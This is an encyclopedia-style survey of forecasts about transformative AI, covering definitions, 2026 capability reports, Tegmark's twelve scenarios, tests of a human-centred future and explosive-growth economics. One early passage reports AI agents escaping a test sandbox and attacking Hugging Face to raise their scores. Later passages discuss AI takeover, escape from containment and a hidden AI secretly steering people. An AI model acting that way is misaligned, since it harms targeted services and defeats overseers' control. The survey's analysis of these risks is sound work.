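# Life after transformative AI: forecasts of the society it could bring and whether people would remain at its centre

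## Transformative AI and the forecasts made about it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists, philosophers, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies have made very different forecasts of the society that would follow. Some expect cheap goods, cured diseases and an end to the need to work. Others expect competition among machines to push incomes down to subsistence level, or expect people to die out or gradually lose their say in public affairs. Some writers would deliberately put AI in charge of government, and a few would welcome it as humanity's successor. Much of the dispute is about whether such a society would still be run by people and for people.

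### The basic terms

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), published by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky described three ways for AI to qualify. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change. It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or the change could come from a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might therefore be transformative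 even if it were useless at most other things.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI could replace a tax accountant one day and a bridge engineer the next. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) distinguishes this term, which describes what a system can do, from "transformative", which describes the scale and speed of its effects. An AGI that the law kept out of most workplaces might change little. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Such a system could plan better than the best generals and outdo the best physicists, whereas a chess program that beats every grandmaster excels in only one field.

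Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors. In the complete version, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes, AI could develop a better model without human researchers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses the same term for AI that only speeds up AI research, which is already happening. News that self-improvement "has begun" can therefore mean either that AI is helping researchers work faster or that it can do the research without them.

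An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers or users intend, or goals that are good for people. These two senses can conflict, since an AI that obeyed a dictator perfectly would be aligned only in the first. In a 2026 failure of alignment, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They did this to raise their scores on a test meant to measure their skill.

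Worries of this kind are older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote in a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that people were creating their own successors. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces today's talk of recursive self-improvement back to Good. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called the event a singularity because he thought the old ways of understanding the world would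 stop working beyond it.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The thirty years within which Vinge expected superhuman intelligence ended in 2023 without it, but the best models now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Models also do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.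 That estimate, published with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, relies on ratings by the company's own models. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks examining the company. METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR credited AI with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but judged that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. Outsiders cannot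 check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The companies' leaders expect the pace of progress to hold or rise. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on 1 December that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that no AI could yet build its own successor, but that one might be able to soon. In May, his co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that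 the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain alignment is. All of these people work for companies that sell AI, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that Amodei's warning appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

### Predictions, conditions, plans and hopes

Descriptions of the world after such AI tend to look alike, whether or not their authors mean them as predictions of what will happen. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) state that their goal in *AI 2027*, which narrates the arrival of superhuman AI in dated instalments, is "predictive accuracy". They made concrete claims so that others could judge years later who had been right. Even this story has to be read carefully, because it has two endings, only one of which could happen. Its dates also need care. The team thought 2027 was the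 single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates, with even odds on either side, were somewhat later.

A conditional forecast describes what would follow if something happened, without predicting whether it will. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* builds five scenarios on two unknowns: whether automated research brings rapid gains or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. To refute the rapid scenarios, a critic has to show that the consequences would not follow from the conditions; showing that progress has levelled off is not enough. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is also conditional, since it describes the benefits of powerful AI assuming things go right.

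The AI Futures Project wrote both *AI 2027* and its next work, *AI 2040*, as stories, but for different purposes. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, and the group calls the work "a recommendation, not a prediction". The objection that governments never behave so sensibly therefore doesn't show that the group forecast badly. It could still be a decisive objection to the plan, because a plan is not much use if nobody will carry it out.

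Some statements about the future describe what would be good, without necessarily estimating how likely it is or explaining how to get there. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises a July 2025 workshop where the researcher Richard Ngo suggested that future beings might differ enormously in intelligence and power, and offered the relationship between parents and children as a model for how they could live together. Such proposals are scarce, and Ngo's depends on whether adults would have good lives in the child's position. Duvenaud, a computer scientist who convened the workshop, said afterwards that nobody had yet described a path he found especially plausible on which human interests are respected after AGI.

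An argument for one of these kinds of claim does not establish another. For example, it may be likely that AI will end up governing even if it should not, and a future in which people live very well beside superintelligence may be possible but unlikely.

### Why the forecasts are hard to test

Besides the long wait, forecasts of transformative AI are hard to judge because only two changes of comparable size, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, have happened in ten thousand years, so nobody has a record of forecasting such changes well. Karnofsky looked for better evidence in surveys of experts but concluded that most respondents were answering off the cuff. He also suspected that people who study the question are unusually keen on the technology. He settled on a probability of at least 10% for transformative AI within twenty years, by 2036. Giving a probability is honest, but neither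 outcome would show that he was wrong. Warnings are also hard to judge because a successful one changes what people do and so looks mistaken afterwards.

Vague wording also makes the forecasts harder to interpret. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists some of the things people mean by AI "timelines": the time until a system has some ability, until it affects the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, or until everyone is dead. When one forecaster wrote in November that humanity might soon lose control of its future, an OpenAI employee remarked that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something much milder.

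Dated forecasts with clear terms are better, though there are few so far. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven loud public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, of which one had come true. Five is a tiny sample, and loudness is a poor basis for choosing it. The verdicts are also coarse. One of the misses is Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic says that Claude passed that mark for the company's own code in September 2026, so the forecast was wrong about the date and too broad, but not worthless.

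Readers can check whether a scenario is internally consistent without waiting to see if it comes true. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that its politics are inconsistent, because a government frightened enough of superintelligence to strike a deal with China would be unlikely to leave the technology in private hands, while a government without that fear would have no reason to make the deal. The objection may be answerable, since governments do leave some dangerous industries in private ownership.

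The same reader also found an arithmetic error in a footnote, which has world output growing by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. That would be a factor of one followed by two hundred zeros. The footnote also says that average wealth rises about 200-fold, so the intended figure is plainly 200-fold. Even that means growth of about 70% a year for ten years, with output doubling every sixteen months, compared with recent world growth of around 3% a year. The gap doesn't rule out the forecast, but it shows how heavily the forecast depends on its assumptions about robots and AI.

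In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, calculates how much faster AI must be making Anthropic's researchers if the company's overall progress has doubled. Capability grows at a rate of a + c, where a is the contribution from better algorithms and c is the contribution from more computing power for training. METR is confident that c did not speed up, so algorithmic progress must have risen from a to 2a + c. If c was between half of a and equal to a, algorithms are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

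Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that output rises with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Doubling output then requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Because the easy discoveries are made first, she raises her estimate to about ten times. Staff at Anthropic put their own gain at about twelve times on average, but this close match is weak support because the gains are self-reported and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If labour counted for two thirds of the result, the same reasoning would give only three to five times before the adjustment for harder discoveries.

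The remaining check is against early signs, and *AI 2027* has done rather well. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), from the blog of its co-author Scott Alexander, credits it with foreseeing how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. In November the AI Futures Project calculated that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is running five months ahead of the scenario. Meanwhile, the group's forecast dates have shifted considerably. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, his colleague Eli Lifland moved the median for a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, from about 2030 to 2027. Revising a forecast when the evidence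 changes is good practice, but dates that shift by years within a few months deserve only modest confidence.

These signs are also almost entirely about the speed of AI progress. A team could correctly predict the month when coding is automated and still be wrong about whether people would keep their incomes or their votes.

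## What it means for a future to be human-centred

People who call a future "human-centred" can mean at least four things, each a separate test: that people survive (survival), that they live well (welfare), that they make the decisions that matter (control), or that whoever runs society does so for people's sake (priority).

A future can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Prisoners survive without living well. Children in a good home live well although their parents make the important decisions, largely for the children's sake, so welfare and priority can exist without control. A country that votes freely for a ruinous war has control but loses welfare. Citizens could also keep control but give up priority by voting to devote their wealth to a god or a machine. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) sketches such a society as one possible response to AI that seems conscious.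 It worships advanced AI and spends heavily on its flourishing, possibly at people's expense. Survival can also fail while the others hold. If everyone freely chose to have no children, the last generation could live well, govern itself and run society for its own benefit until it died out.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about AI. He meant them to cover a wide range, including several in which nobody builds superintelligence. He compares them by whether people exist, are safe, are happy and are in control, but not by priority. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises each in a sentence or two. In these summaries, cyborgs are people with machine parts, and uploads are emulations, digital minds made by copying particular human brains. The four tests sort the summaries as follows.

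| Scenario | Survival | Welfare | Control | Priority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Owners only | Partly | No | Property rights keep the peace between people, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences, but do little for anyone without property. |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | An AI enforces strict rules, and most people approve. |
| Egalitarian utopia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared | People, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and receive a guaranteed income. |
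| Gatekeeper | Yes | Mixed | Mostly | Yes | An AI blocks any rival superintelligence and otherwise interferes little, but technology stops advancing. |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | In appearance | Yes | A hidden AI promotes happiness while preserving people's feeling of control. |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Depends | Controllers only | Depends | People confine a superintelligence, and its controllers choose how to use what it produces. |
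| Conquerors | No | No | No | No | AI gets rid of people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. |
| Descendants | No | Until the end | No | No | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy children. |
| Zookeeper | Some people | No | No | No | An all-powerful AI keeps some people, who lament their fate. |
| 1984 | Yes | Doubtful | Rulers only | No | A human surveillance state permanently bans certain AI research. |
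| Reversion | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | People return to a pre-technological life and give up modern medicine. |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Until the end | No | People destroy themselves by other means before building superintelligence. |

Only the egalitarian utopia comes close to passing every test, and only if sharing priority with uploads counts as a pass. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) published 14,866 responses to questions about which future people wanted and who should control it. In a talk the next year, transcribed in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark described a recent poll in which respondents largely agreed that life should spread into the cosmos. They agreed much less about who or what should be in charge, and some wanted only machines. He reported "total disagreement" about the role of humans. People who volunteer for a survey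 tied to a book on AI are a poor sample of the public, but their disagreement shows that interest in AI does not lead people to the same answer.

### Hard cases

The zookeeper scenario is easy to judge because the people in it are miserable. A harder case is one in which the AI improves the enclosure until nobody complains, with good company, absorbing hobbies and perfect medicine. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that a robot takeover would be good for the human race because people would become pampered pets. Such people would pass on survival and welfare but fail on control. Whether they passed on priority would depend on why the AI kept them. One principle that a sentient superintelligence might follow, according to Van Belle (2026) in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, is to guard older species in case it loses something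 irreplaceable, such as experiences that require a biological body. Van Belle rates this principle highly but has no empirical evidence for it or the others on the list. An AI with that motive would be keeping humanity as a kind of archive, and a few thousand well-chosen people might serve that purpose as well as eight billion.

People might instead bargain for a reserve. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful proposals, describes a deal in which humanity accepts a limited share of the universe in return for survival and flourishing within it. People could then govern their own territory, but nothing beyond it. They would need either bargaining power or generous AIs to get the deal, and some way to make a far stronger party honour it.

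Under a protector god, people hold elections and run companies, and their decisions usually take effect, but a hidden AI steps in when the results would be bad enough. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar case, in which a man decides to do something while a hidden observer stands ready to force him if he wavers. He doesn't waver, so the observer never acts, and Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible for what he did. People under a protector god may likewise deserve credit or blame for much of what they do, but they lack control, because on the largest questions they can only get outcomes that the AI accepts. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Secrecy makes their position worse, because people cannot question or dismiss a ruler they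 don't know about. It also means the AI has to let some people die whom it could save, since a cure for every cancer appearing overnight would give it away.

In the enslaved god scenario, people do control the AI, at least for a while. In his talk, Tegmark described a superintelligence cut off from the internet and used to create wealth "for whoever controls it". He worried that so much power would corrupt the controllers, that the AI might outsmart them and escape, and that enslaving a superior mind might be wrong in itself. Better containment would address the danger of escape but not corruption, which it might make worse by giving the controllers a secure hold on their power. The four tests don't measure any wrong done to the AI, so a future could pass them all even if a suffering mind did all the work.

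In the descendants scenario people die out contentedly, as proud of the AIs as parents are of a cleverer child. Everyone then alive might live a full life, so this future fails the test of survival only if survival means that humanity continues. The comparison with parents is also weak, because children take over from parents who would have died anyway, while AIs could flourish without humanity ending. Tegmark objected that people would not know whether the AIs had adopted their best values or were unconscious "zombies" that had tricked them, and that anyone who did not want human extinction should have a say. Van Belle has little confidence that AIs would favour their makers as family, because that sort of care evolved in animals and human societies. Successionists, who think it would be acceptable or good for AIs to replace people, therefore need an argument that does not depend on the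 comparison with a family.

Emulations who remember being human make survival harder still to judge. Suppose everyone has their brain scanned, in a process that destroys it, and the copies carry on with the same marriages, firms and governments inside computers. Everybody has survived if memory and character make someone the same person, but everybody has died if a person is a living body. The memory view has a problem if someone runs the same scan twice, because both copies remember being the original person but, as two different people, they cannot both be her. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that what matters is that someone carries on a person's memories, character and intentions, which both copies could do, rather than identity itself. Anyone who accepts his reply can count the emulations as people and ask how they live, which in some forecasts is at subsistence level. Anyone who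 doubts that a program can feel will judge that this world fails on welfare as well as survival, even if the emulations seem happy.

A world where a few people own everything poses no such puzzle. Suppose that five families own all the AI and all the robots, and that nobody else's labour is worth buying. If the families are generous, everyone else may live better than today's rich, but they would depend on the goodwill of the families and later of their heirs. Humans would still make the decisions, but only a few of them, so a useful test of human control has to include how many people share it and whether the rest can remove them. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would call this world a failure, since they want AI's prosperity to be shared broadly and decisions about its role in work and society to have democratic support. Free bargaining would not necessarily fix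 it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that bargaining can produce efficient but unfair outcomes if the parties start from very unequal positions.

Enhanced people might gradually stop resembling us, with no generation being the last human one. Each generation could alter its children a little, until after thirty generations their descendants lived for centuries, shared thoughts directly and had little interest in our novels. In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a fictional letter from a blissful posthuman, who urges present-day people to make such a life possible. How such a being came to exist may matter more than whether it counts as one of us. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a liberal pluralism in which nobody may impose their idea of a good life on others and everyone has the right to leave. On that view it would be acceptable for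 everyone to end up alike through free choice, but not through competitive pressure. Parents who enhance a child because unenhanced children can't find work have not chosen very freely. The right to leave also requires somewhere to go and an enforcer that nobody can escape, so people who stayed as they were would still depend on that enforcer.

### Stated ideals

Designers used "human-centred" long before anyone applied it to superintelligence, to mean that a product should suit the needs and abilities of its users. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman applied the idea to AI, arguing that a system can combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control. A digital camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure but leaves the photographer to frame the picture and press the button. This ideal addresses welfare and control for one user at a time, and a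 society whose tools all meet it can still be one that nobody controls. For example, every loan officer at a bank might have a clear screen and an override button while the bank's model in effect determines who can buy a house.

Many experts doubt that even this much control will last. In Elon University's *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report*, 56% of 540 respondents agreed that by 2035 designers would not make smart machines easy for people to control in key decisions. The respondents were invited volunteers, so the figure is weak evidence about experts in general. Others now use "human-centred AI" to mean something much broader than design. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, contrasts the pursuit of superintelligence with "human-centred AI that serves dignity and justice" in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists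 call for a prohibition*.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thinks that superintelligence itself can be human-centred. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AI that always works in the service of people, tends to specialise in particular fields and has limited autonomy. The essay touches on all four tests. Containment is meant to secure survival, and welfare would come from AI companions, better medicine and cheap renewable energy before 2040. Humanity would keep control, staying "at the top of the food chain", and Suleyman gives people priority, writing that "humans matter more than AI". His main example is a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal, against about 20% for doctors.

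A specialist system like that should be easier to contain than one that can do anything, but it is much less than most people mean by superintelligence. Suleyman admits that less safe models may develop faster, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to the problem of containment. In a later essay quoted in Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed*, he wrote that Microsoft would "happily trade some autonomy for control". That control would belong first to Microsoft. Suleyman welcomes outside oversight but does not explain who could overrule the company.

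Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (2026). This bears most directly on priority. In Catholic teaching, human dignity does not depend on ability, so people would keep it even if machines outperformed them at everything. Welfare on this view also requires more than comfort, so a life like that of animals in a well-run zoo would presumably fall short. On control, Leo told AI scientists in October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He added that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026).

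*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* covers the widest range of issues. Suleyman signed it, along with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and about 900 others. It calls for off-switches, limits on monopolies, protection for family life, and a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its supporters may still disagree about what living well means. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, supports the declaration's spirit but calls work essential to human dignity, so a comfortable life without jobs might not satisfy it. In an accompanying poll of 1,004 likely voters, 80% preferred humans in charge with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The poll offered no good option for people who wanted fast progress under human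 control.

### Whether every sentient being should count

All these ideals give people some kind of priority, but many philosophers think moral concern should depend on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, rather than on species. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. This does not mean treating a mouse like a person, since a mouse has no interest in learning to read. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity. He thought it would be reasonable to take our own side if benevolent aliens decided that the world would be better without us. The law has moved a little towards Singer's view, though animals still have far weaker protection than people. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers octopuses and lobsters, which Van Belle gives as an example of the precautionary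 principle that it is better to protect a creature that can't suffer than to neglect one that can.

A future that passed all four tests could still be terrible for animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, and could double that number without failing any of the tests. Some animal advocates think factory farming could not outlast transformative AI, which would make meat grown from cells cheaper than meat from animals and change much else about society. Others point out that several governments have already banned cell-grown meat, and that farm lobbies might push harder for bans as it improved. The first group replies that the politics of 2026 would not survive AGI either. That may be right, but whatever replaced those politics would not necessarily be kinder to animals. An AI that gave people what they wanted would keep slaughterhouses open if enough people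 wanted meat from animals. Wild animals, which far outnumber farmed ones, also suffer from starvation and parasites, and settlers who took ecosystems to other planets would spread that suffering.

Digital minds could end up in a similar position. In one society imagined in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, many people believe that AI is conscious, but only a small minority, comparable to vegan activists, cares about its welfare. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong, discussing Suleyman's essay also titled *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, fears that "humans matter more than AI" will become the view that digital minds raise no valid ethical concerns at all.

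Suleyman came close to that view in September 2026. In an essay quoted in CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*, he wrote that AIs have no rights, feelings or consciousness, and that Anthropic was wrong to train Claude to think it might be conscious. He said that controlling a more capable being that believed it had rights "may well be impossible". *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by November he was open to rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness. The two positions are consistent, but a company that fears losing control has a reason not to look hard for that evidence. Tom's Guide reports that Suleyman proposes keeping speculation about an AI's inner life out of its training and publishing it separately for public review. The reviewers would still need a test for consciousness, and researchers have not agreed on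 one.

People could keep control without claiming to matter more than other beings. A court-appointed guardian must make decisions for the benefit of the person with severe dementia in their care. British legislators have given limited legal protection to octopuses, which have no power over them. People could likewise keep the final say over AI while giving the suffering of a pig or a digital mind the same weight as their own. They might do so simply because nobody can yet reliably check what an advanced AI values.

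Such an arrangement would be fragile because humanity, unlike a guardian supervised by a court, would answer to nobody. Factory farming is a discouraging precedent for how people use that kind of power. Kind treatment would also not be enough for a digital mind as capable of governing itself as a person is, because it would have an interest in doing so. Permanent human rule would wrong such a mind much as the benevolent dictator wrongs people. Human control is therefore easier to defend as a temporary precaution, but ending it could be irreversible. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* also describes a possible society where AIs are equals and may have the right to vote. Minds that can copy themselves could soon outvote everyone else there. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would avoid the problem by never designing AI systems that deserve personhood, but developers would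 need to know which designs those are.

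## Forecasts of abundance

The optimistic forecast links four claims: AI will supply expert labour in bulk, that labour will speed up research, the research will bring cures and cheap goods, and the gains will reach most people. Each claim needs its own support. A drug can work and still cost more than most of its patients earn, so a reader could accept that AI will bring cures and still expect most people to miss out.

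### A country of geniuses

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, October 2024) gives the fullest forecast of abundance. Amodei imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone for weeks at a time. It has no body but can direct robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each thinking ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, roughly the number of professional researchers in the world.

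He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make the idea much easier to believe, but mathematics suits AI unusually well. A proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it within hours or days, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

Amodei rejects both the idea that superhuman intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He asks how much being smarter helps with a given task when other things are scarce. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He names five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Experiments take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few measurements to choose between theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better intelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and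 habits hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power. Physics sets absolute limits, such as the speed of light. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the other limits, for example by developing cell experiments to replace slower ones on animals.

### From research to cures

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He doubts that AI could make them a hundred times as fast, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments can't all run at once.

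His evidence is that a small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that talent is the limiting factor. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

The CRISPR example supports Amodei's argument less than it seems to. Researchers first linked CRISPR to bacterial immunity in 2005, by matching its sequences to the genomes of viruses, and very few of those genomes were available in the 1980s. A shortage of data, one of the limits Amodei himself lists, therefore caused part of the delay. Scientists who make one big discovery also get more money and better students for the next, which is another explanation for repeated success.

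Amodei offers guesses about the medical results of this speed-up, including the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He supports the cancer figure by pointing out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century and take about 150 years to fall by 95%, so AI would have to do more than compress a century of ordinary progress.

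The lifespan forecast is less well supported. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, and Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". That rise came largely from saving children. Another doubling would require slowing ageing, which nobody has shown how to do in people. Amodei acknowledges the difference but still gives the trend some weight. He notes that five to ten years would be too short to confirm that anyone's lifespan had doubled.

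Clinical trials are another possible obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because they worked so well. But those trials also finished quickly because the virus was so widespread that enough volunteers soon caught it. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy fifty-year-olds might take fifteen years to test, however well it worked, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the disease. Amodei says much the same about drugs for ageing.

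### Cheap intelligence and energy

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) extends the forecast from medicine to almost everything people buy. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thinks that with good governance people could then, in theory, have anything else. In his sketch, people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chip plants and data centres.

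Altman expects the cost of AI to fall towards the cost of its electricity as robots take over building data centres. He says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would pay for about 29,000 queries. An agent that works for days uses far more electricity than a single query, so expert labour would not be quite that cheap. Some things, such as land in central Paris, would also stay scarce even if robots could build more flats.

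Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he thinks the world will get rich fast enough to consider policies that were never possible before. He proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi thanks him for publishing the essay but accuses him of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine, when Zvi thinks that by default it will not. They disagree mostly about how likely people are to solve alignment, and all the benefits Altman predicts depend on solving it.

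Wide access to AI also doesn't guarantee people an income. Someone who can use a genius-level AI for pennies gains a superb doctor and tutor, but she can't earn a living by reselling its work, because her customers can use the same AI themselves.

### How growth could become explosive

For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened around 1900, when families in richer countries began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can turn profits into more AI workers much faster than a society can raise and educate children.

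Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses a simple formula to show how AI could change production. In an industrial economy, output is Y = A F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital such as factories, and L is labour. Labour is the scarce input because people can build more factories but cannot quickly produce more workers. Once AI and robots can do any job, the formula becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is the number of machines that do the work of people. Machines can make more machines, so nothing in the formula is then in fixed supply.

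*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year. After ten years of growth at 3% a year, an economy is about 1.3 times its original size. At 30% it is 14 times as large, and at 100% it is about 1,000 times as large. Korinek estimates that advanced economies have grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution, so a decade at 30% would come close to matching that growth.

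Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is that more machines and new ideas could together make growth accelerate. They write output as Y = AK^β, where A is technology, K is the stock of machines, now including AI workers, and β measures how much extra output more machines bring. Part of the output pays for research, which raises A, although new ideas get harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if β plus the responsiveness of technology to research is greater than 1. An estimate for the American economy puts that responsiveness at about 0.32, so β has to exceed only about 0.68, which means that doubling the machines has to raise output by more than about 60%.

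They also show that growth could be explosive without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. In this case, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They assume that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, and that hardware this fast costs about $15,000. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough, and many rich countries save about that much.

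The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its output. The calculation also leaves out the price of a robot body, which many jobs would require. But Erdil and Besiroglu also hold hardware prices constant, although those prices have been falling for decades. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and warn against confidence in any such figure because it requires applying economic models far beyond the data behind them.

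### Tasks that stay slow

The main objection is that a few slow tasks could hold back the whole economy. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Mozart's day. As factories became more productive, concerts became more expensive compared with manufactured goods. An economy that automates most of its work may likewise spend a growing share of its income on whatever it can't automate, and grow only as fast as that part improves. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2018 that growth could stay limited for this reason even with nearly complete automation.

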